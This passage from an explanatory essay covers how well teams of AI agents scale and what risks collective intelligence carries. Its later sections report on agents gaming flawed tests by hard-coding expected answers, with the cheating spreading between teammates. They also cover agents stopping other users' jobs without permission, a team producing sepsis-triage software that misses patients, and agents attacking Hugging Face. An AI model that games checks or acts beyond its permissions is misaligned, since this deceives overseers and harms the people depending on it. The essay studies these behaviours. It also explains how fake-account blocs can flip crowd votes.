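Ord's λ describes how much a team loses but not why. One cause is that some steps can't start until others have finished. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a graph whose points are steps, with an arrow from each step to every step that depends on it. A step is ready when all the steps it depends on are complete. In Chai's standard team, a coordinator starts a new agent on a ready step whenever an existing agent runs out of ready steps.

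Two totals determine how much a team can help. Let W be the time one agent would need to do every step, and L the time needed for the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. A team of n agents cannot finish everything faster than W/n, because that would need more work than its members can do. It also cannot finish faster than L, because no number of agents can start a step before the previous one is complete. If no agent is ever idle while a step is ready, and messages cost nothing, the team finishes within

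L + (W − L)/n

Suppose a report takes one person 20 hours, including 8 hours of interviewing, drafting and editing that must be done in sequence. Two people need at least 10 hours and at most 8 + 12/2 = 14, while a hundred people still need at least 8.

Chai's simulated tasks are modelled on two real searches by AI systems, one for a better way to train a language model and one for a better way to train an image generator. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step after the first layer is a variation on a step in the layer above, and some also combine ideas from other steps. The time a step takes rises evenly from 1 unit in the first layer to 10 in the last.

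A chain through all 17 layers therefore takes 17 × 5.5 = 93.5 units of time. Most steps are in the upper half of the graph, where they take less time, so one agent needs roughly 3,000 units for the whole task. The table shows the two limits calculated from these figures, ignoring random variation and messaging overhead.

| Agents | Time to finish every step | Times faster than one agent |
|---|---|---|
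| 1 | 3,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 300 to 384 | 8 to 10 |
| 100 | 94 to 123 | 24 to 32 |
| 10,000 | 94 | 32 |

Ten agents are nearly ten times as fast as one, but 10,000 agents are at most about a third faster than 100. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle from the million-step experiment is the extreme case, because every move depends on the one before. Extra agents could vote on each move to make it more reliable, but they could not shorten the sequence of moves.

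Chai also measures the value of the best result found so far, which matters more in research than finishing every step. Near the start of a task, about five variations in six improve on the step they came from, but in the last layer only about one in three does. The best result usually lies about 94% of the way down. An agent with perfect judgement could go almost straight to it, skipping most of the other steps. Real agents have to try many branches because they don't know which ones lead to good results, and a team can try them at the same time. A better model may need a smaller team because it wastes less work on bad branches.

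Some starting points are also more promising than others. On a scale where 1 is an excellent result, the best result in a typical simulated graph is worth about 0.83, and only about one graph in six contains a result worth 0.95. A team exploring a graph without such a result can't find one, however many agents it has. If six teams explore separate graphs, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 67% chance that at least one graph contains such a result. This supports OpenAI's decision to give groups different versions of the problem and push them towards different approaches.

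These are simulations, and the shape of their graphs is based on only two real searches. The steps in the simulations also exist before anyone starts work, whereas in mathematics finding the steps may be most of the problem.

### When a team is too large

Messages add a cost that grows with the team. Suppose each extra agent delays Chai's typical task by 0.1 units, because somebody has to read its reports. The time becomes at most

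L + (W − L)/n + 0.1n

As the team grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at n = √[(W − L)/0.1], which is about 170 agents. A team of that size needs about 128 units. A team of 1,000 needs 196, and a team of 10,000 needs 1,094, which makes it slower than a team of four.

The figure of 0.1 is illustrative, but any overhead that keeps rising with team size will eventually outweigh the shrinking gain from extra workers. Designers can limit this overhead by restricting which agents talk to each other. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. If each of the 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes effort went to only one agent, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged a message. Less contact also gives agents fewer chances to copy one another's mistakes or misconduct.

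### More speed or more ability

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026) argues that people expect too much of large teams. Adding agents makes many problems quicker to solve, he says, but does much less to bring harder problems within reach. In the experiments he examines, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as teams grow, and may stop altogether. He says that models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, assume that extra agents add far more than experiments have shown. Without a breakthrough in how agents divide up problems, Naam finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's AI models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

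He also points to OpenAI's own research, where the number of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, ten times as many tokens would yield about 25% more experiments. This is weaker evidence about teams of agents than it first appears, because experiments also need computer chips and staff time, which may have been the limit. Researchers might also use extra tokens to choose better experiments rather than to run more of them.

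The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa takes nearly the opposite view in *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026), arguing that the frontier of AI "isn’t what each model can do in isolation" but what a colony of models can accomplish together. The Navier–Stokes proof is the most obvious supporting example, although the colony shares credit with a new model and the staff who guided it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also more hopeful than Naam. Clark accepts that the figures so far mainly show a gain in speed, but expects larger returns as developers learn to make agents coordinate. He cites an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as a case where agents achieved more together than they would have separately. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Naam and Ord both find diminishing returns, but Ord thinks they are mild enough for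 large teams to make such an explosion more likely.

Some of the optimism rests on an analogy with human societies. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a network scientist's reply to an essay in *Science*, questions whether the analogy applies to AI agents. Copies of one model lack the variety of a human society, but they can learn different things while working, as the group that found the Euler proof did.

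Naam and Giansiracusa disagree less than their titles suggest. If a team finds in four days what would take one agent six years, Naam can call that a gain in speed and Giansiracusa can call it an advance of the frontier. The difference hardly matters to someone who needs the answer this year, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens as developers add more agents. If teams only save time, a million agents could not solve a problem that one agent could not solve with unlimited time, and progress on the hardest problems would depend mainly on better models. In his introduction to Naam's article, the economics blogger Noah Smith wonders how much the limits of teams matter while models keep improving so steadily.

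An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would take one model, stop training it and choose a large set of unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check. They would give each problem the same total number of tokens under three conditions: one agent working alone, many agents working separately, and many agents exchanging messages. Nobody would steer the agents after the first prompt. The researchers would repeat this with budgets ten, a hundred and a thousand times as large, and record the share of problems solved each time.

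If Naam is right, the single agent will match the team at every budget, or catch up eventually, though it will take much longer. If Giansiracusa is right, the single agent will stop improving at some point while the communicating team continues to solve new problems. Comparing the team with the agents working separately would show how much of any advantage comes from making more attempts and how much from sharing ideas.

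If one agent solved 9% of the problems and a team solved 12%, the experiment would need about 1,600 problems in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving every condition the same problems could reduce that number. OpenAI's October effort used about 4,000 problems, so a leading lab already has enough for such a test, although testing the largest budgets would be expensive. Willison used GPT-6 Astra's public prices to value the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the September problems at $15 million. At those prices, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

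## Risks: manipulation, shared failures and whose goals the group serves

Some people hope that human collectives will be a safer route to superhuman problem-solving than AI. Louis Rosenberg, whose company sells the conversational swarm software, makes this case in an article for VentureBeat. He worries that methods for aligning AI with human values create a false sense of security, because nobody can predict how well they will work in the long term. He argues that human values would be "inherent at every level" of a superintelligence made up of connected people.

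In a passage from his 2014 book, quoted in Pollock's reading notes *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that greater collective intelligence need not make a society better off, or even wiser, if wisdom means getting the important things roughly right. He imagines a huge organisation of well-coordinated knowledge workers that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but takes too few precautions against threats to humanity's survival. It grows explosively for a short time and then collapses, even though everyone in it could have ordinary human values.

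### Groups with goals of their own

Firms and states often pursue ends that few of their members would choose. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that such organisations can be agents themselves, because we can't explain what they do without attributing goals to them. A profit-maximising firm may fit economists' model of a purely self-interested agent better than any human does. In extreme cases, a group may act on an attitude that none of its members shares.

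One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures and was sloppy at every level, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Presumably nobody at the company wanted passengers to drown. People throughout the company had human values, but the company had no reliable way of acting on them.

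Rosenberg's side can fairly reply that a group of people can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system, as List notes, may need little or no human input once running. Soldiers can refuse an order, and an engineer can take a story to a newspaper. Human groups also improve slowly, so people would probably have time to notice one becoming dangerous. Bostrom estimates that all efforts to make organisations more efficient raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Conflicting aims among members make a group safer, because a plan that horrifies half of them is hard to carry out. Bostrom treats these conflicts as an inefficiency, which a group of identical programs with one goal would avoid.

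This protection is weaker if members don't know what they are contributing to. A worker who sees only one sentence of a document, or one step of a calculation, has little chance to object to the whole. Conversational swarms also rely on AI agents to choose which arguments to pass between rooms. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simulated vote among people working alone raised the IQ score by 15 points, while the swarm raised it by 28. Nearly half the gain therefore came from a process that AI agents ran, so the system's safety depends partly on the safety of those agents.

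A safer method also has to be good enough for people to choose it. Rosenberg hoped that collective intelligence would keep humans ahead of machines. But as of 2026, AI forecasters roughly match teams of professionals and AI agents have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so developers who want the most capable system have little reason to base it on groups of people.

### The discursive dilemma

A group can also reach a conclusion that its members reject even when they are all honest and careful. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with three judges in a contract case. The law makes the defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract.

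| | Valid contract? | Conduct in breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons consistently, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from both. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

In a more extreme case, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if they think the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. If each employee doubts a different one of these points and accepts the other two, a majority accepts each point, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

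The dilemma also arises in large groups. If 60% of a large crowd accepts each of two premises, and people's views on one are unrelated to their views on the other, only 36% accept both. The crowd will then almost certainly contradict itself by accepting each premise in a majority vote but rejecting the two together.

Majority votes can leave a group with inconsistent views, which matters whenever someone treats the group as a single reasoner. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting other spending. Each vote reflects what most members think, but the party can't do all three without borrowing.

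List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can always avoid this problem while meeting three conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent.
- It gives every member the same influence.
- It decides every question in the same way, using only members' views on that question.

A group therefore has to give something up. It can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, but the three employees would then lose a pay rise they all wanted to keep. It can vote only on the conclusion, but then have no agreed reasons for it. Or it can let a chairperson or a board settle contradictions, which gives some members more power than others.

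The group can also require a larger majority. With k linked questions, its views are sure to be consistent if it adopts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For three questions, the threshold is two thirds, so fewer than a third of members reject each view the group adopts. At least one member must therefore accept them all, and since that member's views are consistent, so are the group's. But with ten questions, each view would need more than 90% support, and the group would leave many questions undecided.

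Voting on the premises can be the best way to find the truth. Suppose both premises are true and each person independently has a 60% chance of judging each one correctly. A large crowd will almost certainly accept both, and so reach the right conclusion. If the crowd votes on the conclusion directly, only 36% will get it right. A designer who wants accuracy therefore has a reason to let the group overrule its members. This makes it harder to claim that the group's decisions are safe because they express what its members want.

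### Distorting an open crowd

Voting on the premises also gives members a reason to lie. Judge 1 thinks the defendant is not liable, but honest votes on the premises lead to the opposite verdict. If Judge 1 falsely denies that there was a valid contract, the majority rejects that premise and the defendant wins.

An outsider can do more damage with fake accounts. Suppose 1,000 people vote online and 55% of them choose the right answer. Someone with 101 fake accounts can reverse the result, although these accounts cast only about 9% of the votes. Close votes are the easiest to reverse. If 75% of the real voters are right, the fake accounts need to cast more than a third of all votes.

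Numerical estimates are vulnerable too, because a large enough bloc can shift even the median. If a third of the entries in Galton's ox competition had been fakes that all guessed far too high, the median would have been the upper quartile of the honest guesses, 1,236 pounds, and the error would have risen from 11 pounds to 39. At sixpence an entry, the fakes would have cost nearly £10.

A coordinated group can also change what the real members think. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) cites a 2018 experiment on social conventions by Centola and colleagues. When about 25% of a group's members stuck firmly to an alternative convention, they could get the whole group to adopt it. A convention has no right answer, so the other members had little reason to resist. It should be harder to change a belief that members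 can check.

Organisers can make fake accounts harder to create by charging for entry or verifying identities. They can also give new accounts little weight until they build a good record, but a patient attacker can defeat this. If the attacker creates 1,024 accounts and has each give a different set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, one will get all ten right. The attacker can then use that account to mislead the group. Requiring a longer record makes this much harder, since each extra question doubles the number of accounts needed.

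Another defence is to screen out suspicious participants. In their IQ study, Rosenberg and colleagues disqualified people whose answers and timing suggested random guessing or cheating. Screening catches careless participants more easily than skilful manipulators, and it gives the organisers some control over the result.

Payments can also encourage honesty. Drazen Prelec, who co-developed the surprisingly popular rule, has proposed paying people more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Answering honestly is then the best strategy, provided everyone else is honest too. A bloc that agrees on its answers beforehand breaks that condition. Prediction markets instead make manipulators risk their own money, although prices do not always recover after being manipulated.

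### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can pick up misconduct by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents cheated by writing code that returned the faulty test's expected answer.

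When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams, who could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with code marked as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The main cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 44% cheated. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

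Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents, who could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

Warnings worked well if they came early enough. A warning from an honest teammate held cheating to 20% when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated despite the same warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

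Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network that always cheated. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. In a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat, so not all of this was imitation. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

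Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict whether it will cheat. About four fifths of Vaid's agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the tasks could be completed honestly. The experiments therefore show that cheating can spread easily, but they don't measure how often it spreads in ordinary work.

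Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This matters most for large teams, because one wrongly accepted result in a shared record can influence everyone who reads it.

### When safety is nobody's job

A team can also behave less safely than one agent even when no member breaks a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

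In one task, the agents had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, at $4,000 each would already bring the average across all 100 to $1,080. The agents therefore had to decide how to balance lives against money.

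With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

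Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Coders kept to their own parts of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did, but the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. On the news task, this explanation consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

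Neither having agents review one another's code nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was for the manager to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and also to write a document setting out what safety required. The safety lead made the team more likely to test and repair its work, while the document seems to have made each coder more cautious.

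These remedies caught more sepsis cases but also led to more patients being treated unnecessarily. The single agent's choice is a reasonable benchmark, but not the only defensible one. The study is still good evidence that a model trained to behave well on its own may not do so in a team of copies.

### Separate agents for separate users

The hospital team shared one set of instructions, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people who needed the same limited resource. It compared one agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had a separate agent. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best achievable result in three of the paper's four settings.

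| Setting | Claude Opus 5, one agent | Claude Opus 5, separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent | Claude Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

The separate agents could message each other. Without messages, the researchers' agents did even worse, at 7% and 2%. In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

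The causes varied. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Qwen's agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between four and seven times per run. These runs usually scored higher overall, despite the harm to those users.

The personal assistants often acted before reading their messages. Other agents nearly always told the one placing the order about the special request, but it had read the message before ordering in only about half to two thirds of cases. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read everything, Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of the cases it had previously failed, compared with 46% when they reran those cases without the block. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 71% to 95%,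 above the single agent's 84%, so separate agents do not necessarily do worse than one.

A single coordinator may also be less attractive in practice than in these experiments. Somebody has to decide whose job waits, and people may not want to give private information to an agent that also serves their rivals. Users who know that urgent jobs go first have a reason to exaggerate how urgent theirs are, just as committee members may misreport their views.

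### Agreement without a reason

Groups of AI agents can also settle on the same choice when there is no reason to prefer it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent began with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. One agent at a time saw what all the others had picked and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree, and they gained nothing by doing so.

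For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where m is the first option's share of the group minus the second's, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the crowd. Suppose 60% of the group favours the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent picks that option 69% of the time, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the next agent picks it only 55% of the time, and the majority tends to fade.

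A group can agree completely only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. That threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows. Llama 3 70B could therefore reach agreement only in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do so in groups of 1,000. These models are now old, but the more capable ones could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

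De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents can reach "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity" (reported in Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The experiment doesn't show this directly, because neither option was right or wrong and an agent had no reason to resist the majority. Vaid's results are closer to what De Marzo fears, since those agents copied something their instructions forbade.

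Agreement is also harmful when a group needs its members to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of nine agents with the same information tended to make the same choice and leave a resource underused. Giving each agent a different number raised average completions from 6.0 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another, but made no significant difference with two others. Giving all nine the same number did not have this benefit.

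Groups of agents have also caused harm outside experiments. Morris (2026) recounts in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Using collective intelligence against catastrophe

Yang and Sandberg are more hopeful. They argue that nearly every global catastrophic risk, from pandemics to nuclear war, depends on how well groups such as governments and scientific communities work. Better collective intelligence would therefore help with many dangers at once, including some nobody has foreseen.

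Groups can spot dangers before a disaster. The geochemist Clair Patterson built a network of people concerned about lead in the environment, and a few atmospheric scientists documented the loss of the ozone layer long before most people had heard of it. Groups can also respond quickly. In a contest to find ten weather balloons in the United States, the winning team took less than nine hours because it rewarded people for recruiting others as well as for finding balloons. Yang and Sandberg suggest that similar methods could find people carrying a dangerous disease.

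Yang and Sandberg think this requires people who know different things, influence that is spread fairly evenly, good ways of sharing data, and institutions that reward cooperation. Many companies instead judge employees by their individual output, and a few accounts dominate online networks. Some of this advice rests on disputed evidence, including the claim that social skills matter more to a group than its members' ability. Most of the experiments involved routine tasks, and Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that their lessons may not apply in an emergency.

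Yang and Sandberg also see conflicting goals as a possible source of strength. They point to shoals of fish, whose members in effect pool what they sense. But pooling works best when members have different information but share a goal, such as avoiding a predator. If two countries want the same river, sharing what they know about it doesn't settle who gets the water. Bostrom's warning also applies here, since a society that gets better at solving problems in general also gets better at inventing dangerous technologies.

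A committed minority can protect a group or mislead it. Patterson's network was such a minority, much like the blocs that can tip a group into a new convention, but it was right. Rules that stop a stubborn minority from swaying a crowd could also silence the people who notice a danger first. It might help to give people extra rewards for being right when the majority is wrong, a proposal by Mann and Helbing that Yang and Sandberg cite.
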